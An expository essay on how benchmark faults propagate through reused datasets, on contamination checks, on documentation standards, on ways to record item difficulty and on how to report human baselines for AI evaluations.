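A shorter chain starts with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One question asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The answer is 240, but GSM8K's key gives 150, which would be right if one of them ate only one apple a day. GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version, copied 150 as the correct answer, and none of its other options is 240. Correcting GSM8K would still leave GSM-MC with a question that has no correct option.

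Reusing a question with new options can also undermine a reference answer that was sound in the original. One MMLU question is about the most common way a virus kills a cell, and its reference answer is apoptosis, a form of cell suicide. MMLU-Pro added an option in which the cell explodes through rapid replication, which describes lysis. Land and Bikel say lysis is cited just as often as the most common way. An audit of MMLU would not have found this fault, because MMLU did not include the lysis option.

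Some ways of reusing benchmark items multiply or concentrate errors. RM-Bench, another test of judging replies, has each reply in three styles, so one wrong label in an original pair is repeated in every version. In JudgeBench's knowledge section, Land and Bikel's method flagged 14 of 97 items for review, compared with 5 of about 1,300 in GSM-MC. JudgeBench's selection rule may explain part of the difference, because it removes questions that GPT-4o always answers correctly, and most of those are sound.

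Withdrawing a whole dataset, like correcting one answer, may not stop researchers from using the old version. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a dataset that went offline on June 2, 2019, after reporting by the *Financial Times*. Copies and derived versions remained freely available, and researchers went on using them in publications.

Users outside the field are even less likely to hear about a fault. Park and Jeoung (2022), in *Raison d'être of the benchmark dataset*, describe a collection of texts that researchers had labelled for politeness. Another team applied the model built on it to the same kind of text, got unexpected results and questioned the quality of the data. The collection has since become part of a package for R, a statistics program, and social scientists who use it in their research can load it without seeing the criticism.

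### Unknown dates and training data

Researchers can test whether a model has memorised a benchmark by comparing its accuracy on items published before and after its training data ends. In a 2023 test described by Eriksson and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved problems classed as easy that were added before September 5, 2021, but solved none of the easy problems added later. Memorisation is the most likely explanation, since both sets of problems had the same difficulty rating.

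Comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff requires a date for every item. Suppose a benchmark has 600 items from before the cutoff and 400 from after it, and the model gets 90% of the older items right and 60% of the newer ones. The overall score is 78%. Without dates, a user sees only the 78% and cannot find the 30-point gap.

A benchmark's release date can be much later than the dates of its items. GSM-MC came out in 2024, but its questions and answers had been online since GSM8K appeared in 2021. A model whose training data ended in 2022 could have been trained on nearly all of them, but a user who knew only GSM-MC's release date would wrongly conclude that contamination was impossible. Bean and colleagues therefore advise benchmark makers to check whether their source material, and not just the finished items, is likely to be in common training data.

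Checking whether a model was trained on a benchmark's items also requires information from the model's developer. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study from October 2024 in which only nine of 30 models came with a report on the overlap between training and test data. If the developer does not disclose the training data, outsiders have only indirect signs of overlap, even when the benchmark's own records are perfect. Land and Bikel found such a sign in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which chose wrong reference answers far more often than similar models. They could not search its training data for the flagged items because its developers had released the data for an earlier generation of their models but not for this one.

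Benchmark makers can add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to their files so that developers can search for it and remove the files from their training data. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) found in *BetterBench* that only a few benchmarks used such strings or encrypted their items, and they add that benchmark makers can't force developers to run the search. A canary string also protects only the files that contain it, and someone who copies the questions into a new benchmark can easily leave it out.

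### How much benchmark makers reuse

Reuse is common enough for inherited faults to matter. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied it with records from Papers With Code, a community-edited catalogue of machine learning papers and datasets. Their main analysis of reuse covered 20,747 papers in 133 research areas, such as image generation or face recognition. For each area they calculated an adoption share:

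adoption = papers using datasets made for other tasks / (papers using datasets made for other tasks + papers using datasets made for this task)

They also calculated the share of datasets used in each area that had been made for that area. The table gives this share for the median area in each field.

| Field | Use of datasets made for other tasks | Datasets made for the area itself |
|---|---|---|
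| All areas | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

In the typical area, researchers had made most of the datasets for their own task but mostly used ones borrowed from other tasks. Only 7.49% of the papers on image generation used a dataset made for that purpose. Twelve institutions had produced datasets that accounted for more than half of all recorded uses, so a mistake at one of them could affect a large part of the field.

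The figures describe 2015 to 2020, before today's language models, and they do not separate datasets that researchers adapted with new labels from datasets they used unchanged. Koch and colleagues stress that borrowing is not a fault in itself. (Eriksson and colleagues' review reports the vision figure as the share of datasets that had been reused from other "domains". In fact it describes how often papers in a typical area of computer vision used datasets from another task.)

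The review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues is more recent. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword and to 522 with a language model, and had 29 experts read those. They found that 42.6% of the final 445 benchmarks reused data from existing benchmarks and that 7.7% took their items from another benchmark alone. Human exams and other existing sources supplied items for 38.2%, and language models wrote items for 31.2%. (A later passage in the paper gives 38.2% as the share that reuse benchmarks or exams, which is impossible if benchmarks alone account for 42.6%.)

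In 12.3% of cases the makers relied entirely on convenience sampling, taking whatever data was easy to get. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with error estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

These percentages are approximate. Two experts reviewed each of 46 papers, and their average agreement across 30 questions was 0.52 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and those may have better or worse records.

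### What benchmark makers write down

Park and Jeoung examined the information that four platforms (Hugging Face, Papers With Code, TensorFlow and PyTorch) provide to people who want to reuse a dataset. All four make data easy to find or load, and their instructions for dividing it into training and test sets are usually good. They rarely describe a dataset's limitations and almost never describe its effects on society.

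Hugging Face's dataset card has a section for limitations, which uploaders interpret in different ways. The limitation given for one dataset of hateful posts is that it covers only English, and for another, that it is small. Neither entry would help a user who suspects that the labels are wrong. Users may also misread the word "curator", which on Hugging Face means the people who collected the data, but in a library or museum means the person who looks after a collection. Somebody trying to report an error could easily contact the wrong person.

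Park and Jeoung describe practices and give examples, but they did not count how many datasets lack each kind of information. Reuel and colleagues came closer to a count by scoring 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria, which they drew from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. At least two team members scored each benchmark on every criterion, from 0 (not mentioned) to 15 (fully met), and agreed on a final score.

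The average score was 10.1 for documentation but only 6.2 for implementation, which includes the availability of working code and data. Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 had no easy script for reproducing the published results, four had a script for only some of the results, and three had one for all of them. For 14 benchmarks, the makers had neither run the same model several times nor reported the uncertainty of the results. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Developers often report results on both without mentioning this difference.

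The team chose well-known benchmarks, so the counts do not describe benchmarks in general. The 46 criteria have equal weight, so a contact address counts as much as a description of how the makers collected the data. The scores do not measure accuracy, because the team did not check whether the reference answers were right.

### Documentation formats

Several standard forms for documenting datasets already exist. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a set of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and labelled it, and which uses they recommend. In the same year, Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, which describe whose language the dataset contains and who annotated it. Data cards and dataset cards are shorter summaries for people browsing a collection.

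All of these describe data, but a benchmark also has a grader and a claim about what the score means. A benchmark card therefore needs to state the ability being tested, the scoring rule, the limits on interpretation and the version. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist that covers much of this. For reused data, they ask makers to name the earlier dataset, report its strengths and weaknesses, explain every change, and compare models' results on the old and new versions. That comparison could have led the makers of MMLU-Pro to check the hawk question, if they had looked for problems that strong models solved in SciBench but failed after the conversion.

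Machine-readable metadata puts such information in fixed fields that software can search. It suits the problem of inherited errors best of the formats described here. If every JudgeBench item included the number of the MMLU-Pro question it came from, a program could list all the items affected by a change to that question. With only a written description of the sources, someone has to match the items to the questions by hand. Even with the metadata, a person would still have to decide what to do with a pair in which both replies were wrong.

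Reuel and colleagues found that almost none of the 24 benchmarks they examined included standardised metadata. More recent evidence is mixed. In 2025, Rafferty and Rajan criticised chest X-ray datasets that are among the most heavily used in medical AI. In 2026, a large group of researchers introduced Every Eval Ever, a common format and public store for evaluation results, including results on single items. Land and Bikel have deposited their 114 models' answers there. This makes it much easier to search for suspicious items, but the store doesn't record where the questions came from.

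Official bodies also have an interest in better records. Eriksson and colleagues note that, under the EU's AI Act, the European AI Board and a scientific panel are expected to help develop benchmarks. A developer would also struggle to meet the validity and reproducibility requirements in the EU's code of practice with a benchmark whose origin nobody can trace.

### Objections

Good records take time to write, and the people who write them rarely benefit. Park and Jeoung cite research on scientific data in general, which found that researchers want to use data rather than describe it for unknown future users. Reuel and colleagues admit that some of their criteria, such as involving subject experts, could be harder to meet for teams with less money and fewer contacts. A few rich institutions already produce most of the widely used datasets, and strict requirements could increase their share.

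The objection is much stronger for some parts of the record than for others. Paying several experts to answer every item is expensive. Writing down the source, date, instructions and selection rule during the work takes little effort, and keeping each annotator's answer takes almost no extra effort. This information may be impossible to reconstruct later, as people who tried to trace MMLU's answers found. A small team could reasonably publish a short record and state in it what they did not do.

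Makers may also fill in a form without checking anything. The Hugging Face cards suggest that this happens, and Reuel and colleagues concede that developers could raise their scores by picking the easiest criteria. They reply that a benchmark meeting only the easy criteria is still better than one meeting none. This is fair for working code or a contact address, which users can test themselves, but less convincing for a statement such as "experts verified all answers", which may lead users to skip a check they would otherwise have made. Bean and colleagues recommend publishing the completed checklist with an explanation for each skipped item. Reviewers could then ask for evidence, such as the experts' separate answers to 50 random items.

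A detailed record might help developers train for the test. If the makers name the exam their questions came from, a developer can train on other years of the same exam. If they publish the templates, a developer can generate thousands of similar questions, as one research team did with VSI-Bench to show how far its scores could rise. This risk comes mainly from disclosing sources and templates. The annotators' qualifications, their rate of agreement, the dates and the version history would help a developer very little. Makers can also keep some items private, as Bean and colleagues recommend, and publish the full history of the rest. If both sets came from the same process, a model that does much better on the public items has probably trained on them or on similar ones.

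Even a complete and accurate record does not make a reference answer right. A full history of the hawk question would state that a language model wrote the wrong options, that the key was B, and that JudgeBench compared the replies with that key. All of this would be true, but the key would still be wrong, because the prey falls along a path of 209.1 metres. An auditor could use the record to decide where to look, but someone would still have to work out the integral to check the answer.

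## Missing records of difficulty and human performance

Eriksson and colleagues note in their review that benchmarks often lack difficulty ratings and human scores. Without them, a user who sees a score of 80% can't tell whether the questions were easy or whether a person would have done better.

### The mix of easy and hard items

Suppose two benchmarks test the same skill. In benchmark A, 80% of the items are easy and 20% are hard. In benchmark B, 40% are easy and 60% are hard. A model gets 95% of the easy items right and 30% of the hard ones, so its scores are

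A: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82%

B: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 56%

The 26-point difference comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard items. A better model that gets 97% of the easy items and 45% of the hard ones right would score 66% on B, below the weaker model's 82% on A. If both benchmarks marked each item as easy or hard, users could recalculate the scores for the same mix. With equal numbers of easy and hard items, the weaker model would score 62.5% and the better one 71%.

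Benchmarks meant to test the same ability can differ widely in difficulty. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) compares one DeepSeek model's scores on four benchmarks that their makers all describe as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. People who cited only the highest or only the lowest score could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason.

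A change in the mix of easy and hard tasks can also look like an improvement in the benchmark. GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified, the checked subset. Developers had estimated that 77.8% of the original tasks would take less than an hour, compared with 91% of the checked ones. This difference could explain part of the rise, but it would have raised the score to only about 19%, even if all the tasks GPT-4o solved were ones estimated to take less than an hour.

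OpenAI also compared tasks with similar time estimates and found that success rates rose within each group. Removing broken tasks can cause such a rise, but changing the proportions of the groups cannot. On SWE-bench Lite, another subset, success rates within each group stayed about the same, so its higher scores came from an easier mix of tasks. OpenAI could make this comparison only because it had a difficulty estimate for every task.

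### Four ways to state difficulty

| Measure | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Author's rating | The judgment of the benchmark's makers | They may misjudge what others find hard |
| Human success rate | Test results from people | It depends on who took the test |
| Human time | Timed work or experts' estimates | Long tasks are not always difficult |
| IRT estimate from models | Right-or-wrong results from many models | It depends on which models took the test |

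FrontierMath's tiers are difficulty ratings by its makers. Epoch AI describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. It says a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. These descriptions give a fair idea of the training a solver needs, but not of how many people with that training would succeed. Tiers 1 to 3 also form a single set of 295 problems, so a score on the whole set doesn't show how a model did at each level.

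Authors' difficulty ratings can be a poor guide to what is hard for models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions. They rated the 682 questions that asked for a short written answer as low, medium or high complexity. Nearly all the models did worst on the high level, but they did best on the medium level. The hardest kind of question was a supposedly simple one, naming the judge who decided a case. The average correctness score was 0.24 on those questions, compared with 0.51 on questions about the difference between two legal concepts, which the team had rated as medium. The ratings may be right for lawyers, who can look up a judge's name in a minute, but wrong for these models, which had no internet access and had to answer from memory.

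A human success rate comes from actual results, but only for a particular group. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that AI researchers often test whoever is easy to find, such as graduate students or online workers. They propose using the whole world's population as the reference group and converting success rates into levels:

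L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of people who would answer correctly, and B is a base that the team estimates for each ability. If B is 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3.

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues started from existing results, such as those of the PISA school tests. They then asked a language model to estimate how the world's population would do, given its ages, schooling and languages. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from a subgroup's. This is a sensible test, but it can't show that the much larger step from a school test to the world's population is accurate.

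SWE-bench Verified records difficulty as the time three developers estimated an engineer would need for each task, assuming the task was sound and the engineer could solve it. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 39% of the tasks had estimates under 15 minutes, 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, and the rest longer. Tasks with longer estimates had larger official fixes, which changed an average of five lines in the shortest group, 14 in the next and 50 in tasks of one to four hours.

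The time estimates are better for sorting tasks into easier and harder groups than for predicting how long a person will need. When the research organisation METR had engineers do four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the scale, and the engineers may not have known the code well. The groups are still useful for comparing models, which the testing company Vals AI found differed most clearly on tasks rated at 15 minutes to an hour.

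The time an item takes also depends on its length, not only its difficulty. If an item contains ten simple additions and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The item takes longer than a single addition and more models fail it, but it doesn't require better arithmetic.

An IRT estimate of difficulty can be calculated without human test-takers. Manrique and colleagues used the answers of 15 models to 305 multiple-choice questions, but they consider the estimates for individual questions imprecise because there were so few models. All 15 models answered 95 of the questions correctly and all 15 missed another five, so the results show only that these 100 questions are very easy or very hard for this group of models. The estimates can also change when researchers add new models, and a new question has no estimate until many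 models have answered it.

### Hard, unfair or broken

A question that every model fails may be hard, unfair because the models lacked something they needed to answer it, or broken because the question or its answer is wrong. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten multiple-choice questions that the fewest models answered correctly. Five had no correct answers from the 15 models, and the other five had one each.

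| Likely cause of failure | Questions | What the failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option was "both" or "none" | 2 | Models may avoid such options |
| The question referred to a document the models did not have | 2 | Nothing about their legal knowledge |
| The law was recent or very detailed | 2 | The models did not know it |
| The question depended on a specific case | 1 | Unclear |
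| The question was ambiguous or legal opinion was divided | 2 | The models may have had a defensible answer |
| An option contradicted itself | 1 | Nothing about their legal knowledge |

The contradictory option was "thirty percent (10%)". Manrique and colleagues call only this question flawed, but they also report that two others asked about a 2014 resolution without supplying its text, another was ambiguous, and a fifth depended on a disputed doctrine about when the legal protection of life begins. At least half of the ten questions are therefore poor evidence of what the models know. All ten had passed an expert review, although in most areas of law a single expert did the main check.

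Whether the questions about recent law are fair depends on the benchmark's purpose. One concerned a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. It is fair if the benchmark is meant to show whether a lawyer can rely on a model today, but unfair if the benchmark is meant to compare how well models reason about law they have seen.

Brand and Denain also tried to separate hard tasks from invalid ones in SWE-bench Verified. Of its 500 tasks, 85 had not been solved by any of the five leading systems. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. The other 26, about two-thirds, seemed hard but fair. OpenAI's later audit found faults in a larger share of the tasks it checked (59.4%), but it covered different tasks.

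Difficulty and faults can also occur together. Of the 1,699 tasks that OpenAI's developers reviewed, about 22% (roughly 377) were estimated to take over an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these long tasks as it could, but only 45 ended up in SWE-bench Verified. So about 12% of the long tasks passed the review, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. A larger code change probably leaves more room for an incomplete description and overly strict tests. In FrontierMath, however, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier, a slightly smaller share than in the other tiers.

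When models fail an item, the best evidence that it is hard rather than flawed is that a qualified person has solved it with the same materials. A solution by the person who wrote the item doesn't count, because they already know what it was supposed to mean.

### What a human baseline should report

A human baseline is the score that people get on a benchmark. It can show that the items are solvable and how models compare with people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the reports on 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave one without stating how many people took part. Only one report mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The reports don't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the human studies, though the studies themselves may have been careful.

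*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, calls for the number of participants in the human baseline, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them, as well as what resources they could use and how their test differed from the models'. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why. The table adds pay, which can affect how hard people try, and uses the main online study in *HumanVQA* as an example.

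| What to report | Why it matters | *HumanVQA*'s online study |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Experts and the public may score very differently | US residents fluent in English, from the recruitment site Prolific |
| How many | A few people can be unusually good or bad | 100 people, with four to nine answers per item in each viewing condition |
| Time | Rushed people make more mistakes | An 80-millisecond view or as long as they liked |
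| Tools | A calculator, web search or zoom can change the task | No zoom |
| Pay | Low pay or piece rates can encourage careless answers | $14 an hour |
| Uncertainty | A small lead may be due to chance | A 95% interval of 79.4% to 82.5% for the best condition |

The report should also state whether the human score is the average person's or the majority answer's. The majority answer of five people who are each right 70% of the time can be right 84% of the time, so a model that scores 77% would score higher than the average person but lower than the group.

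### Viewing conditions and tie rules

Kang and colleagues took 96 items from each of ten image benchmarks and reduced each item to two answer options. They varied how long people saw the image and whether people read the question first, and gave the same items to 20 models.

| Condition | Time with the image | Question first? | Human accuracy | Models that beat people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | No | 66.9% | 13 of 20 |
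| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Yes | 68.7% | 13 of 20 |
| Free viewing | Unlimited | No | 75.8% | 7 of 20 |
| Guided search | Unlimited | Yes | 81.0% | 6 of 20 |

Seven models scored above or below people depending on how the people viewed the image. On RealWorldQA, one of the ten benchmarks, human accuracy differed by 24 points between the glimpse and guided search.

Published human scores can differ even more from these results. For V\*, which asks about small details in large images, the published score is 98.95%, but people in the guided search condition got only 60.6%. A model that scored 80% would be far below the published human score but far above the guided search score. The two tests are not strictly comparable because they used different numbers of items and options. But Kang and colleagues' version had fewer options, which should have made it easier. People more likely scored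 lower because they could not make out the details on a fixed-size screen without zooming in.

Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard because it is closest to how models take the test, but they warn that people can do better than they do with it. They also recommend giving people and models the same answer options. When they restored the original two to five options on 192 items, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26.

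When researchers combine several people's answers into one, the result can depend on how they count ties, such as when three of six people answer an item correctly. Kang and colleagues' human accuracy figures average individual answers, so ties don't affect them. But the researchers also calculated a majority answer for each item, to see whether people and models fail on the same ones, and counted ties as correct. Ties occurred on 76 of the 960 items in the glimpse condition and 34 in guided search. If someone used the majority answers as the human score, counting ties as wrong would lower it by 7.9 percentage points in the glimpse condition and 3.5 in guided search.

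The tie rule also affected which people the models resembled. When ties counted as correct, eight of the 14 models that read the image and question together made mistakes most like those of people in guided search. That number fell to five when the team dropped tied items.

GPT-4.1-mini answered each item under four different prompts, and on 35 items it tied, with two right answers and two wrong. If these ties count as half right, the model scores 83.5%, 2.5 points ahead of people in guided search. If they count as wrong, it scores 81.7%, which is within the margin of error of the human score.

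### Rating items by what they demand

Zhou and colleagues address the problem of different mixes by rating items from all benchmarks on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", with a written description and examples for every level.

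GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its agreement with the consensus ratings of five people averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

To measure an ability, the team plots a model's success rate against the demand for that ability, using only items on which no other demand is higher. The model's ability is the demand level at which it passes half of the items. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the items used for that estimate. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the team calculates that adding 500 copies of each level 5 item would lower this percentage to below 40%. The ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

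These ratings also explain the DeepSeek model's four scores. Its ability is 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K item demands only 2 and 1 respectively, while OlymMATH Hard items often demand 4 or 5. GPQA demands less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but more scientific knowledge, which is probably why the model did slightly worse on GPQA.

A demand rating requires only the text of an item, unlike an IRT estimate, so it can help predict results on items no model has tried. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The AUC for separating items the model passes from items it fails was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The predicted chances of success were off by an average of about one, two and four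 percentage points, respectively.

A prediction from the model's average score alone has an AUC of 0.5, because it gives every item the same chance. A language model trained to predict from the questions' text did about as well as the ratings on familiar tasks but worse on new ones (0.79). The ratings therefore capture something that carries over between tasks. But an AUC of 0.75 still means the program puts about one pair of items in four in the wrong order. That may be good enough for choosing between models, but not for trusting a single important answer.

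The "new" benchmarks also came from the same collection of 20, and the predictions may be less accurate for ordinary work. The strongest models tested, such as OpenAI's o1, are now well behind the best, and the collection has very few good items above level 5. Zhou and colleagues say the scales will need higher levels as models improve. The ratings can also make testing cheaper. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose a small part of a benchmark that preserves its variety of demands.

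### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

One objection to all the human measures is that the tasks that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people. The Colombian models were better at explaining legal concepts than at naming a judge, and language models have long been able to solve some advanced mathematics problems while making mistakes in simple arithmetic. If difficulty for people does not predict difficulty for models, recording human success rates and times is of little use for interpreting a model's score.

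Romero and colleagues reply that people's and models' errors are correlated if researchers choose a good measure of difficulty. They cite a study of simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, in which success fell smoothly as measured difficulty rose. They also cite METR's finding that models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer.

In *HumanVQA*, items that were easy for people were rarely hard for most good models. For 518 of the 960 items, at least 85% of people answered correctly in guided search. Of these, 261 were solved by all of the 11 strongest models that read image and question together, and only two were missed by nine or more of those models. But each of the 20 models also solved between 32 and 71 items that most people got wrong. For the 11 strongest, about three-quarters of such items came from three benchmarks, including V\*, where the small screen was probably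 a large part of why people got them wrong.

Models and people agreed only modestly on single items. The best match between a model and the majority of people had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others in guided search. Human difficulty therefore predicts a model's performance reasonably well on a large group of items, but poorly on a particular item. It works best as a predictor when people and models fail for the same reason, such as a long chain of reasoning, and worst when the cause affects only one of them, such as a small screen or a lack of internet access.

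Benchmark makers should record human and model results separately for each item. If people find an item easy and strong models all fail it, the models may have a real weakness, or the prompt or grader may be faulty. The makers should find out which before labelling the item "hard".
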